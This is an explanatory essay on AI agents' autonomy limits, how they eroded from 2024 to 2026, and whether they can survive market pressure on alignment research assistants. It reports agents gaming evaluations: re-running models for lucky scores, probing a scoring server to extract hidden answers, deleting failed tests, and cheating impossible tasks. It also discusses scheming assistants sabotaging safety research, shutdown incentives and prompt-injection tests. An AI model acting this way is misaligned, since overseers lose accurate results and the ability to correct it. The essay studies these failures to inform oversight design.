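# Can Limits on AI Agents' Autonomy Survive Commercial Competition?

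## What autonomy limits are and why a laboratory would impose them on research assistants

An autonomy limit is a rule or setting that restricts what an AI agent may do, or how long it may work, before a person must check its work or make a decision. AI companies set these limits on the agents they sell and on those that work in their own research teams. The limits matter most for alignment research assistants, which are AI systems that help people learn how to make AI do what people intend.

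Suppose a researcher wants to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. She plans to train a small model on examples in which the model keeps its correct answer, and she gives the job to an AI assistant twice. In the first run, the assistant asks for her approval before every action. She reads the training examples before training starts, and she rejects one script because it copies questions from the test that will later score the model. The job takes her whole afternoon and covers one version of the idea. For the second run, she turns off the approval prompts and goes home. By morning, the assistant has trained, scored and ranked a dozen versions, but nobody has read the training examples. The top-ranked version may be a better method, or it may be a mediocre one that the assistant scored repeatedly until it got a high score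 by chance.

The case is invented, but the last possibility has occurred in practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 work unattended for up to 48 hours on sycophancy and nine other faults. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 resulting methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had simply re-run the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

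### Agents, turns and four kinds of limit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. A turn is one stretch of agent work between two human inputs. In Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic times a turn from when the agent starts until it stops because it has finished, has a question, or has been interrupted by the user. The researcher's agent worked in many short turns during the afternoon and one long turn overnight.

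A background agent works without anyone watching and reports when it finishes or gets stuck. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani lists background sessions and scheduling among Claude Code's features, and similar automation in OpenAI's Codex. He describes the user's part at the high end of autonomy as "management by exception". Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the International AI Safety Report, is quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* as saying that a chatbot keeps a person in the loop, whereas an agent can work on a problem for "hours, days".

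A laboratory can cap an agent's autonomy in four ways:

- **Approval of single actions.** The agent asks before each step, or before each step of a certain type. The burden on the person grows with the number of steps.
- **A horizon limit.** The agent may work only so long, or on a task only so large, before someone reviews what it has done. Inside that window it needs no permission.
- **Limits on access and resources.** The laboratory decides which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach and how much computing power it can spend.
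- **Human choice of goals and plans.** The agent may carry out the work alone, but a person has picked the question, and perhaps the approach as well.

An agent can be tightly limited in one of these respects and almost free in another. Chen and colleagues' agents chose their own training methods and needed no human approval for their actions, but their access to computing and data was limited. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor, and the operating system, rather than an instruction, kept the final test data out of reach. A second AI model read the code before each training run and could reject it. People had chosen the ten faults and the tests that measured them. In a follow-up experiment, the team tightened the fourth kind of limit by letting the agent create training data but not propose new ways of training.

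Agents can also get around limits on access. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let nine Claude agents choose their own ideas and working steps but removed the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which they worked. The agents could only send predictions to an outside server and receive a score. Some still recovered answers, in a way the researchers had not foreseen. These agents picked the five test items they were least sure of, submitted both possible answers for each while keeping everything else fixed, and noted which one raised the score. Access limits hold only as far as their designers have anticipated how agents could use each channel left open, such as the score in this case.

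### One published scale

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents on five levels according to the role left to the user. They illustrate every level with the same model, tools and request, in which a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
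| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent draft a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Can edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks for preferences and direction | Can comment, pause and request changes |
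| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and returns only for passwords, obstacles and consequential decisions | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The label "approver" can mislead. That level is near the top of the scale because the person decides only what to do about obstacles and whether to allow a few marked actions. An assistant that must ask before every action, as the researcher's did in the afternoon, belongs much lower. Her overnight run belongs at level 5, or at level 4 if the assistant would have stopped to ask for a missing password.

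Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and their example supports it because the model and tools stay fixed. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user at every step. If the two were not separate, each gain in capability would automatically remove the limits, and there would be little point in asking whether they can last. Anthropic instead treats autonomy in practice as the combined result of the model, the user and the product's design, so a developer controls only part of it.

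The scale also omits restrictions on tools, which Feng and colleagues put under "agency". They reserve the word "autonomy" for how far an agent works without its user. Their example of low agency and high autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision. The scale would therefore place Chen and colleagues' agents near the top of its five levels without recording the restrictions on them. A laboratory that wants to contain an assistant will care about both agency and autonomy, and the term "autonomy limit" covers both. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research organization GovAI, comes closer to this usage by scoring the code that runs an agent on two attributes, impact and oversight.

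### Who sets the limit

In February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but many changed the setting. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. A default like this has less effect on experienced users than on beginners.

A laboratory's management can impose a rule that individual researchers cannot simply switch off. Such a rule might include a 48-hour budget and sealed test data, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, although those were the terms of one study and not company policy. A self-imposed limit is one that a developer chooses to adopt and can choose to drop.

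Outside bodies can also set limits. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which a third party such as the UK AI Security Institute or the evaluation nonprofit METR tests an agent and states the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A legislature could go further and require some form of human control. Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells the agents that such a law would slow down, but judging by the usage figures, people do seem to tire of approval prompts or stop seeing the need for them.

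Who imposes a limit largely determines how it can end. A user can lift their own limit in seconds, and a company can drop its own rule at a meeting. A joint limit, which binds several developers by agreement or by law, is harder to leave and, unlike the other two, also applies to competitors.

### Why limit a research assistant in particular

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security association ASIS, describes an AI system as misaligned when it has "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". Alignment research aims to detect and prevent misalignment. Much of it is ordinary experimental work, like the work the researcher gave her assistant, and laboratories have an obvious reason to hand as much of it as they can to AI assistants.

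The basic reason for a laboratory to limit a research assistant's autonomy is that an assistant whose own alignment is unproven would otherwise shape the methods people use to check its successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes automated alignment research as a chain. Agent N and its human colleagues develop alignment methods for the next system, Agent N+1, and gather evidence about it. That evidence is used to estimate P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence), where scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then helps produce the evidence about Agent N+2.

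A scheming assistant could corrupt the chain deliberately. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers assistants that sabotage research and assistants that withhold good work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain can fail even without sabotage. Many questions in alignment have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Training rewards research that convinces human reviewers, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will be errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

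Errors can also be correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that Agent N+1 is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If a single shared assumption determines whether all ten are right or wrong, and it has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance is one in five. Copies of one model, with the same weights and training data, are more likely to share mistakes in this way. In most sciences later work would expose the mistake, but here a laboratory might deploy a misaligned system before that happens.

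Nobody knows how often this would happen. Bowkis and colleagues cite misbehaviour that testers have measured, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of cases when it faced impossible coding tasks, but their argument concerns failures that nobody catches. If they are right, approval prompts would do little, because a person can approve every command in an experiment and still misjudge the result. Having people set the goals and judge what the evidence shows as a whole would address the problem more directly. People keep those tasks in the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In the later stage, agents take over much of this work, and the human role shrinks to something like that of a funding body reading its grantees' reports.

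The alternative to restraining an assistant is to build one that accepts correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named this property and set four requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves people's ability to correct it and any new agents it creates, which is especially important for an assistant that helps build its successors. Corrigibility is broader than willingness to shut down on request, which later work such as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats separately.

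Soares and colleagues also showed why the property is hard to engineer. They modelled an agent that maximizes one utility function in normal operation and another once someone presses a shutdown button. The agent gains by keeping people away from the button if shutdown offers too little utility, and by provoking them to press it if shutdown offers too much. They found no design that met all their conditions. An autonomy limit restricts what an agent can do without changing what it is disposed to do, which is why they thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

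Laboratories are already putting the chain into practice. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten faults, so the scores are weak evidence about alignment as a whole, but a weaker model did most of the work of correcting a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and that human oversight of such research "remains essential". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

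That process is a reason for caution with research assistants, but also the strongest reason to let them work freely. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer. If the first runs at machine speed while the second depends on scarce, slow human researchers, safety work falls behind. He sees room for a compromise in which people review automated research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, but he acknowledges that each added margin of safety may make a laboratory less competitive. A laboratory that sends its assistants back for review every few hours finishes less research, and its competitors need not impose the same limit.

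## How coding and research agents moved to long unsupervised work, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, few people asked how many hours an AI assistant should work between reviews. Programmers, who adopted AI tools earlier than most other professionals, used two kinds. Code completion tools, which GitHub Copilot had made popular from 2021, suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT drafted longer pieces of code, which the programmer pasted into a file, ran and fixed. A person carried out every step that changed anything, so the tools took no actions that needed approval.

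### From suggested lines to delegated tasks

The start-up Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 and called it the first AI software engineer. Devin had its own command line, code editor and web browser, and could plan a job, write the code, run it and fix the errors. Cognition gave it up to 45 minutes for each of 570 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Devin solved 13.86% of them without help, so a user who gave it similar bugs would have had to finish or redo about six in seven.

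Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a research preview. It ran in the programmer's terminal, where it could read and edit files and run tests. The programmer stayed at the keyboard because the default settings required permission for each edit or command.

Four products that appeared in May and June 2025 moved the agent onto remote computers, where it could go on working after the user had closed the laptop. They differed in what they left to the person:

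- **OpenAI's Codex** worked on each task in a separate sandbox holding a copy of the project, at first without internet access. OpenAI told users to review and validate all the code by hand before using it.
- **GitHub's Copilot coding agent** accepted a bug report in the way a colleague would and returned a draft pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The developer who had assigned the task could not be the one to approve the result.
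- **Google's Jules** showed the user a plan, which the user could change, before it edited anything.
- **Cursor's background agents** let the user look in on the work, send further instructions or take over.

All four stopped requiring approval for most individual actions and relied on the sandbox to contain mistakes. Their makers had thus replaced the first of the four kinds of limit with the third. People still chose the task and decided whether to accept the finished change.

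### What the advertised hours measure

Once agents worked in the background, their makers began to advertise how long the agents could run. The advertised times rose from minutes to days in about a year, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Product or model | Advertised length | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code | More than 45 minutes | Manual work that the agent replaced in early tests |
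| May 2025 | Codex | 1 to 30 minutes | Usual running time of one task |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | One run at a customer, the retailer Rakuten |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | Long runs that Anthropic had observed |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | Long runs in OpenAI's internal evaluations |
| January 2026 | Cursor's agents | Close to a week | Elapsed time of one project shared by many agents |
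| April 2026 | Google's Agent Runtime | "Days at a time" | What the hosting service allows |

Only the Codex range describes ordinary use. The runs of 7, 24 and 30 hours were exceptional, and a company or its customer chose to report them. The announcements did not include the number of failed attempts. These runs show that an agent could work that long, but a customer would need to know more before leaving one alone for a day. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) reports that one of the Sonnet runs produced an 11,000-line chat application resembling Slack.

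Google's seven-day figure is the loosest. Its example was a week-long sales campaign, much of which is spent waiting for replies. Osmani also describes agents that pause mid-job, wait hours for a person's approval without using computing power, and then resume. An agent can therefore "run" for seven days while doing an hour's work and consulting someone at every important step.

### How an agent keeps going for days

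Both the models and the software around them limited how long agents could run. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its performance declines as the text accumulates. A new session starts with no memory of the previous one. Models also tend to overrate their own work and so report unfinished jobs as finished.

One popular remedy, the "Ralph loop", is a short script. It picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from that task and some saved notes, and calls the agent. Then it runs the tests, records what happened, updates the list and starts again. The agent starts each round with no memory of the previous ones, but the list and notes are saved in files. Anthropic developed a more elaborate version in which one agent sets up the project and expands the request into a list of features, and another works through the list over many sessions.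 The instructions forbid removing or editing tests, because agents tended to delete tests they failed.

Cursor's engineers had to redesign their system twice. They first let agents with equal status write to shared files, using locks to prevent collisions, and found that the agents avoided difficult changes. Removing the locks eliminated a bottleneck, but the agents still had trouble coordinating. In the third design, planner agents explore the code and issue tasks, worker agents carry them out without consulting one another, and judge agents decide when a round is complete. Agents do much of the supervision in such a system.

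By mid-2026 ordinary customers could buy most of this ready-made. In April Anthropic launched a hosting service called Claude Managed Agents. Claude Code and Codex both added commands that start an agent on a schedule or keep it working until it meets a goal. In August Anthropic made "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with automated checks, the default in Claude Code. OpenAI published a specification called Symphony, in which each item on a team's task board gets its own agent and workspace.

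The person's work shifted to the beginning and end of the run. They have to write down in advance what counts as finished and set a budget, then judge the result afterwards. Osmani advises against vague goals, such as a better user experience, and recommends ones that a program can measure, such as a page that loads in under a second. Chen and colleagues' ten faults suited this approach because each came with a test. Much of the rest of alignment research is a poor fit because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, many of its questions have no clear standard of success. Reviewing the result also takes a lot of human time, and Osmani lists the time needed to audit 24 hours of agent activity among the unsolved problems.

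### How much autonomy users gave their agents

Advertised records show what an agent has done once. The most detailed public evidence on ordinary use is the study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent, from its public interface for developers. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link one call to the next. It could also follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but this is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and Claude classified them by difficulty, risk and human involvement.

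The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly all the growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggested two causes for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced ambitious hobby projects with narrower work tasks. The newsletter Latent Space reported that the figure recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

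Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model, or an agent that divides the work among several helpers, finishes the same job in a shorter turn. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out much of the scheduled and background work through which autonomy grew most in 2026. Even so, they show that a small group of users was letting agents work longer on their own while the typical user changed very little.

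Experienced users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may instead come from which users stayed. The comparison covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been inclined to let agents run from the start.

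Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the hardest tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In these exchanges users direct the agent in ways that a rule about approval prompts would not capture.

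Among customers using the developer interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

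Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. From this and the steady rise in the longest turns, the company concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It argued that turn length would have jumped with each new model if it had depended on capability alone.

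The steady curve is decent evidence that habits and product design matter. The internal figures are weaker evidence for the overhang, because Anthropic released stronger models during those months, and better models would raise success and reduce interventions even if trust stayed the same. Success on a programming task also doesn't show that nobody needed to check the work. But if the overhang is real, strict limits could put a laboratory at a disadvantage, because a competitor could get more work from the same model just by changing its settings.

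Later figures suggest that people still chose the direction of the work while handing over its execution. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, running to April 2026. According to Osmani's summary, people made around 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did around 80% of the execution. VibecodedThis, in *Anthropic's 2026 Agentic Coding Report*, writes that engineers also reported using AI in roughly 60% of their work but being able to fully delegate only 0 to 20% of tasks.

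### Why a time horizon is not a running time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that the agent completes with a given probability. Claims about long-running agents often cite this figure, but it measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

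METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β governs how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. For an 80% chance of success, t must be shorter; if β is 1, it must be a quarter of h. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would then reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 10 hours.

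Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent finishes in 40 minutes a job that takes an engineer five hours, the job counts as five hours in METR's measure and as 40 minutes in Anthropic's measure of turns. An agent that spent all night failing to fix a bug that an engineer could fix in an hour would not raise its horizon. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an assistant that tries a dozen versions of a short experiment overnight has not done a long task by METR's measure.

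Anthropic's study compared Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes at the time. The company acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable but took them together as a further sign of the overhang.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributed the wide interval to a shortage of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast only weeks earlier that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16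 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used a new collection with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the working-week figure are estimates. The same weakness existed in January, when METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

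The headline figure of a week of human work comes from METR's standard tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can score. When METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff might use, the staff judged none of them good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had fallen clearly below it a year before. Designing a good evaluation is close to the daily work of an alignment researcher, so a laboratory may learn more about its assistants from this small test than from the headline figure.

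### Research agents and OpenAI's "intern"

Research agents developed alongside coding agents, starting with tools that read existing sources. Google added Deep Research to its Gemini assistant in December 2024, and OpenAI released a tool of the same name in February 2025. Both searched the web and wrote a report with references, which took OpenAI's tool 5 to 30 minutes. Users posed the question and had to check the sources, and Google's tool also showed them its research plan for approval.

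Google's AI co-scientist, also announced in February 2025, uses a group of agents to generate hypotheses for a goal that a scientist describes in ordinary language. The agents criticize the hypotheses, rank them in a tournament and improve the winners. In one trial, the system took two days to arrive at an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already reached the same explanation through years of experiments but had not yet published it. The scientists supplied the question and had the experimental evidence that the answer was right.

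In May 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, introduced Robin, a system that proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a form of macular degeneration. Robin suggested the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Kosmos, which FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific released that November, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours and reads about 1,500 papers in a typical run. Early users estimated that one run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. Independent scientists who checked its reports found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

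OpenAI aimed to automate AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. These goals included no test that outsiders could use to judge success. As the first date approached, people at OpenAI began to say the company had reached the first goal. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. When GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

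Three days later, OpenAI declared the target met in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As in METR's measure, this is the time a person would need, not how long the agent runs. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The intern's autonomy is therefore limited in the fourth sense, because humans choose its goals, however freely it works within a task.

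By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of their own. According to an AI classifier, the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome it could determine. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

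In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave more detail on where the agents remained unreliable. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A manager could reasonably let an agent check training runs overnight while having a person closely supervise its work on inference.

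The writer Ramez Naam used the same data to argue against forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work inside the companies. His figures, as Faisal gives them, are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's results for comparable models are 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible. His comparison provides little evidence about Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind.

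Naam's figure is in minutes and OpenAI's is in days largely because Naam's requires an 80% success rate. An agent can complete some tasks of several days and still often fail at short ones. By Naam's estimate, a researcher who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time would have to assign work in pieces of about 15 minutes. A researcher who can easily recognize and discard failures can assign far more work at once and let the agent run.

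## How much of the change market pressure explains

Within about a year, the makers of coding agents removed most of their approval prompts while competing for the same customers. Competition is an obvious explanation, and other changes over the same period may also have contributed. Models improved, so their work needed less supervision. Users grew tired of prompts. The makers also built safeguards that took over some of the checking they had asked users to do.

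### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations could be partly true. They differ on who should act first and on what should accompany the change.

| Explanation | Who should loosen limits first | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between makers | One maker, with competitors soon after | Makers advertise autonomy and loosen limits even when models and safeguards have barely changed |
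| Better models | Users of the strongest models | Limits loosen in jumps after model releases, and errors do not rise |
| Prompt fatigue | Users, with or without a maker's help | People approve dangerous actions along with safe ones, especially after many prompts |
| Better safeguards | Makers, once an automated check passes its tests | Users keep their prompts until the check is available |

Fatigue would erode limits even if only one company sold agents. Rivalry needs at least two, and customers who can tell them apart.

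### From one prompt to a new default

The commercial argument begins with the attention that a prompt costs. Suppose an agent works for w minutes between prompts, and each prompt takes a minutes of someone's time, including the time needed to remember what the agent was doing. A person who did nothing but answer prompts could keep

n = 1 + w/a

agents busy. With four minutes of work between prompts and one minute per answer, that makes five agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic. In the invented example, w would rise to 36 minutes and n to 37.

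In Vorwerck's article, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four agent sessions open, and nobody runs 37. He still has to choose the tasks and read the results, so removing prompts helps him less than the formula implies. The benefit is more obvious at night. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. A single prompt at 10:05 could have stalled it for the whole night.

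Most of these interruptions end in approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature of OpenAI's Codex, in which a second agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of those 720 actions and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

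When customers try out two products, the one that stops less often will look faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode themselves, so they may have already been more productive or had more work that was easy to delegate.

This kind of self-selection can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. Early adopters of AI tools had been producing far more pull requests than their colleagues even before adopting them, by nearly two standard deviations. Comparing each developer with their own earlier output gave an estimated gain of about 12% on first using AI, which grew over the following months. The study covers AI tools in general, so it can't be used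 to correct Anthropic's figure for auto mode, but it shows how misleading a simple comparison of users and non-users could be. A manager may still switch products because of a figure like Anthropic's, whether or not auto mode caused the difference.

The last step is to change the default setting for new users, which a maker has a reason to do once enough customers want fewer prompts. Anthropic changed the default for its individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and it stopped charging Claude Code users on those plans for the extra computing that the automated check requires.

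### What the makers advertised and when they moved

Agent makers have openly advertised longer runs and fewer interruptions. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* promoted a model that had worked independently for more than seven hours in testing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature as a research preview, called the old default safe but said that with it "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". A few weeks later, on 23 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that auto-review would let Codex "work longer with fewer approvals".

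The products were converging before that. Four makers moved agents into remote sandboxes within two months in 2025. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%, and Codex and GitHub Copilot use the same approach. Copilot and Cursor also offer modes that skip all approvals.

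Rivalry would explain this pattern, but so would a problem that all the makers shared. A few weeks is a short time to copy, test and release a feature like auto-review, and OpenAI had evaluated it on internal traffic from March. Zhou had also started building his own version at Nuro before Anthropic released auto mode. His program sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. He wanted it because engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but security and legal risks ruled out skipping them.

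Trębacz and colleagues give reasons much like Zhou's. They write that prompts had "large productivity costs" and were leading users to switch off protections. They do not mention Anthropic, but that is only weak evidence against its influence, since companies rarely admit to following a competitor.

When Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI in August, it chose to compare safety. It commissioned a test of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode. A company has an interest in publishing a test it wins, but this one suggests that makers expect customers to care about safeguards as well as speed, so competition can reward some kinds of limits.

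### Users removed limits before the default changed

Many users had stopped answering prompts well before August. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of the rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can run shell commands. Also, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

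Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with "python". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but changed his mind after two hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*.

Better safeguards cannot account for this, because someone who bypasses permissions has no automated check in place of the prompt. Better models might account for some of it. Altman's reason was that the agent seemed to do reasonable things. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could simply mean most commands are harmless.

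Other evidence points more clearly to fatigue. In an experiment run for Anthropic, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands placed among ordinary prompts, and they did worse as the session went on. Those commands would be no safer coming from a more capable agent. In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 people used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt had appeared but gave too little information about what the command would do.

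The same people still exercise control when they have something worthwhile to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They seem to have given up only on supervising single actions, so a laboratory may have less trouble getting its researchers to pay attention if it asks them to approve plans.

Fatigue and market pressure are hard to separate completely, because people tire of approval prompts sooner when they are behind schedule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Delivery pressure comes from the user's employer and its customers, so it would remain even if agent makers stopped competing.

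### What happened to human review at work

This pressure reached reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They nearly met that target in April 2026. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

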